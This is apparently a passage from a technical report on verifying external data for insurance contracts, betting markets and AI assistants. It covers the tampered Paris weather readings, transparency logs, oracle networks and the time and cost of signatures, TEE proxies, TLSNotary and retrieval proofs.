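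A plausibility limit on the temperature alone would not have helped, because 21.9 °C is warm but normal for April. data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* for the station gives an average April maximum of 15.8 °C and an April record of 28.6 °C. A limit on the speed of change, say 3 °C in 15 minutes, would have flagged both evenings, and Hallali's phone alert was a check of this kind. Natural changes sometimes exceed such limits. In 1943 a warm wind in Spearfish, South Dakota, raised the temperature from −20 to 7 °C in two minutes. A flagged reading should therefore go to another check instead of being discarded.

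The humidity readings add a little evidence. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. The fall in humidity that Hallali saw suggests that something heated the air around the instruments, which makes a software fault less likely, but a warm wind could produce the same fall.

An attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them. According to The Straits Times, the trader who made $21,398 had bet that the day's maximum would not be 18 °C, so a reading of 19 °C on that mild afternoon would presumably have won the same bet without attracting attention. The same limits can also reject correct data. A rule that refused any DAI price more than 5% from a dollar would have blocked the implausible $1.30 price and spared Compound's borrowers, but it would also have rejected the real price in March 2023, when DAI fell to around 90 cents.

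The simplest way to wait before acting is to use the middle value of three consecutive readings. For April 15 those are 16, 22 and 16 °C, so the result is 16 °C, which removes the spike. This method delays the result by half an hour and also removes any real peak that appears in only one reading. To get past it, an attacker would have to stay next to a public road and heat the sensor for more than half an hour.

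A longer wait lets other people object. A day would have been enough to learn that no other station recorded the jump, but on April 7 an innocent fault was still the leading explanation. Météo-France's complaint became public only in the week after the second jump. A two-week wait would have been long enough for the complaint to come out before payment, but it would also delay every honest winner's payment. The contract would also need a rule for what happens once somebody objects. If it then pays on the provider's corrected value, the provider's staff make the final decision.

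**Public append-only logs.** A transparency log is a public list that the provider can add entries to but cannot remove or change entries in without detection. The provider puts each reading in a Merkle tree and signs the root every time the list grows. Each reading comes with a short proof that it is in the list.

A second kind of proof lets users check that the log is append-only. With four readings, the root is R4 = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)). When the provider adds two more, the new root is R6 = H(R4, H(h5, h6)). A user who kept R4 asks for H(h5, h6), hashes it with R4 and checks that the result is R6. If the provider has altered the third reading, no value it can send will produce the new root.

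This arrangement makes equivocation much harder. If the policyholder's 40.1 °C and the insurer's 39.6 °C are in the same list, anyone who reads it will find two entries for one station at one time. To hide this, the provider would have to keep two lists and show each customer a different one. Independent witnesses can prevent that by signing a root only after checking that it extends the last root they signed. If customers require signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

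Website certificates already depend on this method. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have refused newly issued certificates without evidence of logging, so a false certificate for a weather service's domain should at least appear in a public log. Logging only preserves the evidence, so someone still has to monitor the logs to notice the false certificate.

In Paris, a log would not have revealed a problem, because everyone saw the same 22 °C reading. It would have recorded that reading and preserved it even if someone later corrected the archive. A log helps against revision, equivocation and, if its entries are numbered by time slot, omission, but not against someone heating the sensor with a hair dryer.

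A contract can make the provider pay for errors. The bettors had no such contract with Météo-France, which publishes its readings for aviation, and prosecutors said in April that nobody had filed a complaint against Polymarket. Even a contract that promised faithful transmission of the instrument's readings would not have covered April 15, because the service did transmit them faithfully. The contract also has to cover the instrument itself, including who has physical access to it. Data suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees they receive, which may be a tiny part of an insurance payout.

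Liability gives the provider a reason to buy the camera and the padlock beforehand, but it doesn't help detect a false reading when it arrives. With a centralised provider, a signature is most useful for establishing liability, because a provider that has signed a false reading cannot later deny having sent it.

People caught the Paris readings by looking at neighbouring stations and the bets, which none of the checks on the data included. A Polymarket reviewer who saw both together would probably have stopped the second payout. The first is less certain, because even the people who knew the station best suspected drift or maintenance for a long time. Human review is also slow, and a reviewer who has approved 500 normal readings in a row will be inclined to approve the next one. It makes most sense for large payments that an automatic comparison has already flagged.

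If the Phoenix insurer could use only two of these measures, the best choices would be the comparison with neighbouring stations and a short wait. Both help protect against a thermometer that is broken or has been deliberately heated, and heating one is by far the easiest attack. The log matters more where the provider has something to gain from a false reading.

### The case for one provider

Relying on one provider has advantages. It makes clear who is responsible for errors. If the IRS publishes a wrong figure, the IRS has to correct it, but nobody in particular may be responsible for an error in a median of many values. Data from one source also arrives sooner, because a program that combines several has to wait for the slower ones.

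Often there is no independent second source. Only the IRS announces the inflation-adjusted deduction, and every other site copies it. For a temperature, the parties can agree that one station's published reading settles the matter. An insurance policy can then cover "the maximum that the service publishes for this station" rather than the actual air temperature. Polymarket's Paris bets worked this way, so a trader who had picked 22 °C won under the rules regardless of what warmed the sensor. This avoids disputes over the real temperature, but anyone who wants to change the outcome knows which sensor to heat.

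Kalshi made this kind of choice in August 2026. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi will settle some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company, the firm behind The Weather Channel app. On August 14, that data replaced the National Weather Service's for the daily high in New York. Kalshi's climate and weather bets were on pace for $1.1 billion a year.

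Kalshi can hold The Weather Company to an agreement, which it could not do when it relied on figures from the National Weather Service, a public agency. But The Weather Company will show Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website, and it may earn a fee when readers follow its links, open an account and trade. The National Weather Service had no such interest. A fee on new customers gives the company a stake in how much people bet, not in which side wins. That is a weaker motive than a trader's, but it could make the company slower to announce that a popular market had settled on a wrong number.

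Gil's article presents weather markets as much harder to trade on with inside knowledge. If Météo-France's suspicions are right, the events in Paris four months earlier are a fairly direct counterexample. Anyone at a data company who sees a reading before the public does also has ordinary inside knowledge. If The Weather Company's figure for New York rests mainly on the official station, heating that station's sensor would still change it. If the company blends many inputs, one sensor matters less, but the result is harder for outsiders to check.

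### When more operators help

Whether an oracle network improves on a centralised provider depends on where the extra operators get their data. This can be checked by tracing each operator's value back to the instrument or decision that produced it and counting the distinct origins, so twenty-one operators that all rely on the same thermometer count as one source.

Those 21 operators still keep the data coming when one operator's server fails, and if the source does not sign, they outvote a relay that changes the number. They can also catch equivocation, where the provider tells the policyholder one thing and the insurer another. The operators compare their answers in every round, so to avoid being caught, the provider has to guess which requests come from them. None of this protects against a false value that the provider gives to everybody.

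More operators reading Coinbase would all have reported the same $1.30 for DAI. Using more exchanges would have helped, because Coinbase's price was out of line with other markets, and the median of five exchanges would probably have stayed much closer to a dollar. More stations would have helped with the Paris bets in the same way, but the parties would have had to agree beforehand to bet on the median reading from several places around Paris.

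Recalculating the tax deduction helps verify it, while adding more operators does not. The law ties the yearly increase to a published price index and specifies how to round the result, so an assistant, or the person who maintains it, can calculate the figure and compare it with the one on the IRS page. That check does not depend on the IRS's web host, staff or keys, but it does depend on the government's price statistics, which also come from a single provider.

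## What the checks cost in time and money

A program can recalculate the tax deduction or check a signature in almost no time and for almost no money. Proving where an unsigned web page came from takes seconds. Proving that a search ran correctly can take over a minute, and settling a disputed answer from an optimistic oracle can take days.

### Measured times

The times for TLS transcript proofs come from TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (May 2026). Grigor and colleagues timed language model calls made directly, through a TEE proxy and with a notary. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) now compete with VeriRAG on zero-knowledge proofs of retrieval. The oracle delays come from Chainlink and Pyth documentation and from UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*.

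| Check | Time | Test conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a document | about 0.1 ms | Python program on a Mac; an HMAC tag stood in for an Ed25519 signature | Patil |
| Hash of a stored document | about 1 ms | Same program | Patil |
| TEE proxy | 3–170 ms added | 500-byte request, 1 KB reply, five language models, client in a data centre | Grigor and colleagues |
| Notarised model call, first message | 0.6–1.1 s added | Same | Grigor and colleagues |
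| Notarised model call, 32nd message | 4.3–5.2 s added | Same, with the whole conversation sent again each time | Grigor and colleagues |
| TLSNotary, proxy mode | 1.0–1.6 s | 1 KB request, 2 KB response, native program, simulated fibre, 5G and cable | TLSNotary |
| TLSNotary, MPC | 3.6–14.5 s | Same | TLSNotary |
| Proof of a search, VERIF | 5.9 s and 11.6 s to make, 0.6–1.5 s to check | 32 million vectors and 8 million longer ones | Zhang and colleagues |
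| Proof of a search, zkRAG | 50 s to make | 1 million vectors, one processor thread | Jiang and colleagues |
| Proof of a search, VeriRAG | 96 s to make, 3 s to check | 37 GB dataset | Lin and colleagues |
| Chainlink price feed | When the price moves 0.5%, or when a timer runs out | Ether price in dollars | Chainlink |
| Pyth cryptocurrency prices | Every second | $500-a-month plan | Pyth |
| UMA answer that nobody disputes | 2 hours | Default setting | UMA |

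The tests used different machines and networks, so small differences between rows mean little. VERIF and zkRAG also prove different search methods, which is one reason their times of 5.9 and 50 seconds are not directly comparable.

Patil's use of a stand-in for the signature probably has little effect on the timings, because a real Ed25519 check also takes around a tenth of a millisecond on a current processor. Cleaning the text takes longer than both cryptographic steps, at about 5 ms per document. For a store of 100,000 documents, Patil estimates ten minutes of extra processing when the documents arrive and 37 MB of records. Each question then takes about 10 ms longer than the typical 500 ms, and half of that extra time is spent looking for insiders' contradictions.

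### Why MPC-TLS takes so long

With MPC, the client uploads about 30 MB to the witness before contacting the website. Most of this data is garbled circuits, a scrambled form of the TLS calculations that lets two parties compute together without showing each other their inputs. The client and witness then exchange about 40 rounds of messages during the handshake, and each round must wait for the previous one.

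These two figures account for most of the measured time. The table uses the connection speeds from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* and treats the stated latency as round-trip time.

| Connection | Uploading 30 MB | 40 round trips | Measured, MPC | Measured, proxy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable (20 Mbps, 20 ms) | 12 s | 0.8 s | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G (30 Mbps, 30 ms) | 8 s | 1.2 s | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
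| Fibre (100 Mbps, 15 ms) | 2.4 s | 0.6 s | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Proxy mode has no such upload and needs fewer rounds, so its speed advantage is largest on slow connections, falling from 12.5 times at 5 Mbps to 1.8 times at 1 Gbps. Running the client in a browser added 0.3 to 1.2 seconds in these tests. TLSNotary has since released a first beta version with speed improvements, so current times are probably somewhat lower.

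Peer moved its payment checks to a TEE for speed and reported that the time per check fell from about 30 seconds to under one. TLSNotary replies that the 30 seconds came from an older proxy system and that its own proxy mode takes under two seconds. On those figures, Peer's users save about a second compared with TLSNotary's proxy mode, but they have to send their login credentials into somebody else's hardware.

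### Why fast calls suffer most

Grigor and colleagues found that TEE proxies made model calls take roughly 1 to 20% longer. Notarised calls took 15 to 80% longer than direct ones at first. By the 32nd round they took about 2 to 7 times as long, and close to 8 times as long with the fastest model.

By the 32nd round, the notary added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to every model's response time, so the percentage increase was much larger for fast models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 4.6 seconds to answer directly, so its time roughly doubled, while the time for Mistral's smallest model rose from three quarters of a second to nearly six seconds. A slow model also hides some of the delay, because the client can prepare the next notarised channel while it waits for the current answer, whereas a fast model answers before the preparation is finished.

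The first-message figures seem to leave out this preparation. Elsewhere in the same paper, a single notarised call to the small Mistral model takes 2.69 seconds in total, compared with 1.33 seconds in the first-message results. A single unplanned call by an agent should take closer to 2.69 seconds.

The growth over 32 rounds occurs because each request to a model service repeats the whole conversation. By the 32nd round the client is sending about 47 KB, and a notary that accepts 64 KB per session would reach its limit about ten rounds later. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep the requests short. An agent that fetches ten separate web pages doesn't have this problem, because each request is new.

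### A budget for ten calls

Suppose an agent makes ten calls in sequence, each with a request and response about as large as those in TLSNotary's tests. The times in the table include both the time the service itself takes and the time the proofs add. For the TEE proxy, the table uses 0.1 seconds per call, the average of the five measured differences.

| Method | Ten calls to a service that takes 2 s | Ten calls to a service that takes 100 ms |
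|---|---|---|
| Plain HTTPS | 20 s | 1 s |
| Signature and hash | 20 s | 1 s |
| TEE proxy | 21 s | 2 s |
| TLSNotary, proxy mode | 30–36 s | 11–17 s |
| TLSNotary, MPC | 56–165 s | 37–146 s |
| Proof of each search, at VERIF's speeds | 85–150 s | 66–131 s |

A person who asked a tax assistant to prepare a return might accept proxy-mode proofs that lengthen the wait from 20 seconds to 30. With a weather service that answers in 100 ms, the same proofs make the ten calls at least 11 times slower, and MPC on a cable connection makes them 146 times slower. Only a signature keeps these calls fast, and the weather service has to supply it.

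Making the calls in parallel helps proxy mode a good deal. It helps MPC much less on a slow connection, because ten proofs still need 300 MB of uploads, which take two minutes over cable. The client can do much of this work before it contacts the website, which shortens the wait but uses just as much data. Preparing early also helps because a server may close a connection that stays open too long (TLSNotary, 2025).

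An insurer that checked the Phoenix temperature once a minute over cable could finish each MPC proof in time, but it would upload about 43 GB a day.

### Oracle delays and fees

A Chainlink feed updates when the price moves by a set percentage, called the deviation threshold, or when a set time, called the heartbeat, has passed since the last update. The first ten of 990 entries on Chainlink's *Data Feeds* have thresholds from 0.25% to 2%. Some heartbeats last several hours, so if the price barely moves, a feed that is working as designed can show a price that is hours old.

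If a temperature feed had to update only after a 0.5% change and last showed 39.9 °C, it could keep showing that value until the air reached 40.1 °C. An insurance program that paid at 40.0 °C could then miss a payout it owed. Such a program should fetch a fresh report at the agreed time instead of reading the stored value.

Chainlink advises applications to pause or switch to another mode if the latest answer is too old. Developers also have to keep that age limit up to date. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (April 2026) announced tighter settings for nine feeds on the Arbitrum blockchain. A program that still allowed the old heartbeat would be slow to notice if one of those feeds stopped.

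Pull feeds supply fresher data, but somebody has to request and pay for it. According to *Data Streams Billing*, Chainlink sells its low-latency reports only by subscription, with prices on request. Pyth's data was free until July 31, 2026. Its cheapest plan now costs $500 a month, and access to all its asset classes costs $10,000 a month. On the cheapest plan, an application that needs one price a day pays about $17 for each. None of the listed plans covers weather, so the Phoenix insurer would need another source.

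A program also pays a small fee each time it writes a new Pyth price to a blockchain, as Pyth's *Why Update Prices* explains. A proposal on Pyth's forum for the second quarter of 2026 kept the target at $0.01 to $0.015 per update, not including the blockchain's transaction charge. At that rate, hourly updates would cost at most about $131 a year, and updates every second would cost $864 to $1,296 a day.

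Applications that use UMA choose the delay themselves. The default is two hours, and UMA advises against anything shorter. It gives insurance as the classic case for a longer delay, because payouts are rare and large, need some thought, and can usually wait a day. If somebody objects, the vote usually takes two to four days, but it can take longer. According to UMA's *FAQs*, it goes to another round if no outcome gets 65% of the staked tokens. UMA says 99.8% of requests settle without a dispute.

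Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* lists a $2 reward for a correct answer and a $750 bond. Someone who proposes answers only for the reward loses money unless more than 99.7% of them are accepted. A larger bond deters false answers better, but fewer people can then afford to propose or dispute an answer.

### Costs outside the computer

A weather service can sign a reading in a fraction of a millisecond, but it has to protect the signing key all year. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the browser company Brave replaces its payout-signing keys every month and requires several operators to approve each payout. AWS is advertising its own product, but a provider whose readings release money would need a similar routine. Monthly changes also create work for customers. If an insurance contract names the signing key, it should name a long-lived key that signs the monthly ones, or the parties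 will have to amend the contract every month.

Audits also have to be repeated for every release. TLSNotary points out that a matching program hash in a TEE's attestation doesn't show whether the program is honest. Someone has to read the source code, build it and compare its hash with the attested one. When TLSNotary wrote about Peer in June 2026, Peer had promised to publish its source code but had not done so. On a phone, the app that checks the attestation also comes from Peer, so a careful user has to audit that too.

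A publisher pays once to sign a tax page, however many people read it. If the page is unsigned, each reader who wants evidence has to make or obtain a transcript proof. A million separate MPC proofs of one page would need about 30 terabytes of uploads, or roughly $2,700 at a common cloud price of nine cents per gigabyte. The publisher could save its readers that expense by signing, but it has little reason to because it gets little of the benefit.

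The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tested accepted only 4 KB of uploads and 16 KB of downloads per session, which is too little for many ordinary web pages. Operators can run their own notary, but then they have to persuade others to trust it. In Grigor and colleagues' design, an agent's identity document also names the notary's software version, so upgrading the notary changes the agent's identity. TLSNotary has already moved from the tenth alpha version in their sample document to a beta. More changes are likely, because the project is 75% of the way through its plan, according to PSE's roadmap.

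### Ways to pay less

The cheapest proof is one that a system makes once and uses many times. A tax assistant can prove the origin of the IRS page today, store the result and answer thousands of questions from it. The risk is stale data. If a page changes on average every T days, at unpredictable times, and the assistant checks it every d days, its copy is out of date for about

d / (2T)

of the time. For one change a year, weekly checks give about 1% and daily checks about 0.14%. The share of wrong answers may be higher, since people probably ask most about a tax change just after it happens. A stored result can also outlive the key behind it, so the cache needs a record of which key or notary each entry depends on. If someone revokes the key, the assistant can then drop those entries.

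Combining requests saves almost as much and adds less risk. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) describes a shortcut for responses that the client is willing to reveal in full. The client gives the witness the key for that direction of the traffic and skips the expensive proof of the contents. With this shortcut, an MPC session on a cable connection took about 14.5 seconds whether the response was 1 KB or 51 KB. An agent that needs readings from ten stations could request them all at once and spend 14.5 seconds instead of 145, if the weather service allows it. Keeping even one byte private brings back the full proof, which took about 3 seconds for 51 KB, so developers may be tempted to reveal an account number to save time.

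Publishers can also combine many items under one signed Merkle root. A service with 1,000 stations would then make one signature a minute instead of 1,000, and each reading would need ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to link it to the root. Someone who wants only the Phoenix reading saves nothing, because they still have to download the signature as well as the hashes. Each reading also has to wait until its batch is signed, and a program that releases money must not treat the reading as signed before then.

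An assistant can also answer first and verify before it acts. It can show the $16,100 deduction at once, generate the proof in the background and enter the figure in a tax return only when the proof is ready. Until then, the user may rely on a number that turns out to be wrong, so the screen should show that the check is still running. If the proof comes from a second visit to the page, the program has to compare the two copies. A live temperature may differ between them simply because it changed between visits.

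UMA describes a variant in which one party pays immediately and collects the money after the challenge period. A broker could pay the policyholder on the day of the heatwave and wait for the insurer's payment, charging for the delay and for the risk that somebody successfully disputes the reading.

Proofs of retrieval take so much computation that *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu et al., 2026) produces them only on request. The provider commits to each version of its collection and answers normally, and a client can later demand a proof for any answer. This deters cheating only if clients ask often enough. If they check 1% of answers at random, a provider that cheats 300 times has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one that cheats once has a 99% chance. Clients should therefore always check answers when a lot of money depends on them.

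For web data, TLSNotary lets a developer switch between MPC and proxy modes with a configuration setting, and recommends MPC for high stakes and proxy mode for everyday checks. An insurer could use a TEE proxy for routine readings and an MPC proof before a payment, since a 15-second wait matters little on a $10,000 claim.

The limit should be based on all the money that depends on a reading, not on the size of each payment. One reading from the Phoenix airport might settle 5,000 policies of $200 each. No single policy would justify a strong proof, but one forged temperature would cost the insurer $1 million.

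Refusing a payment can be costly too. If the insurer makes proofs only for readings of 40 °C or more, a policyholder refused over a reading of 39.6 °C has no proof to check. The program should therefore make a proof of the day's highest reading whether or not it leads to a payment.
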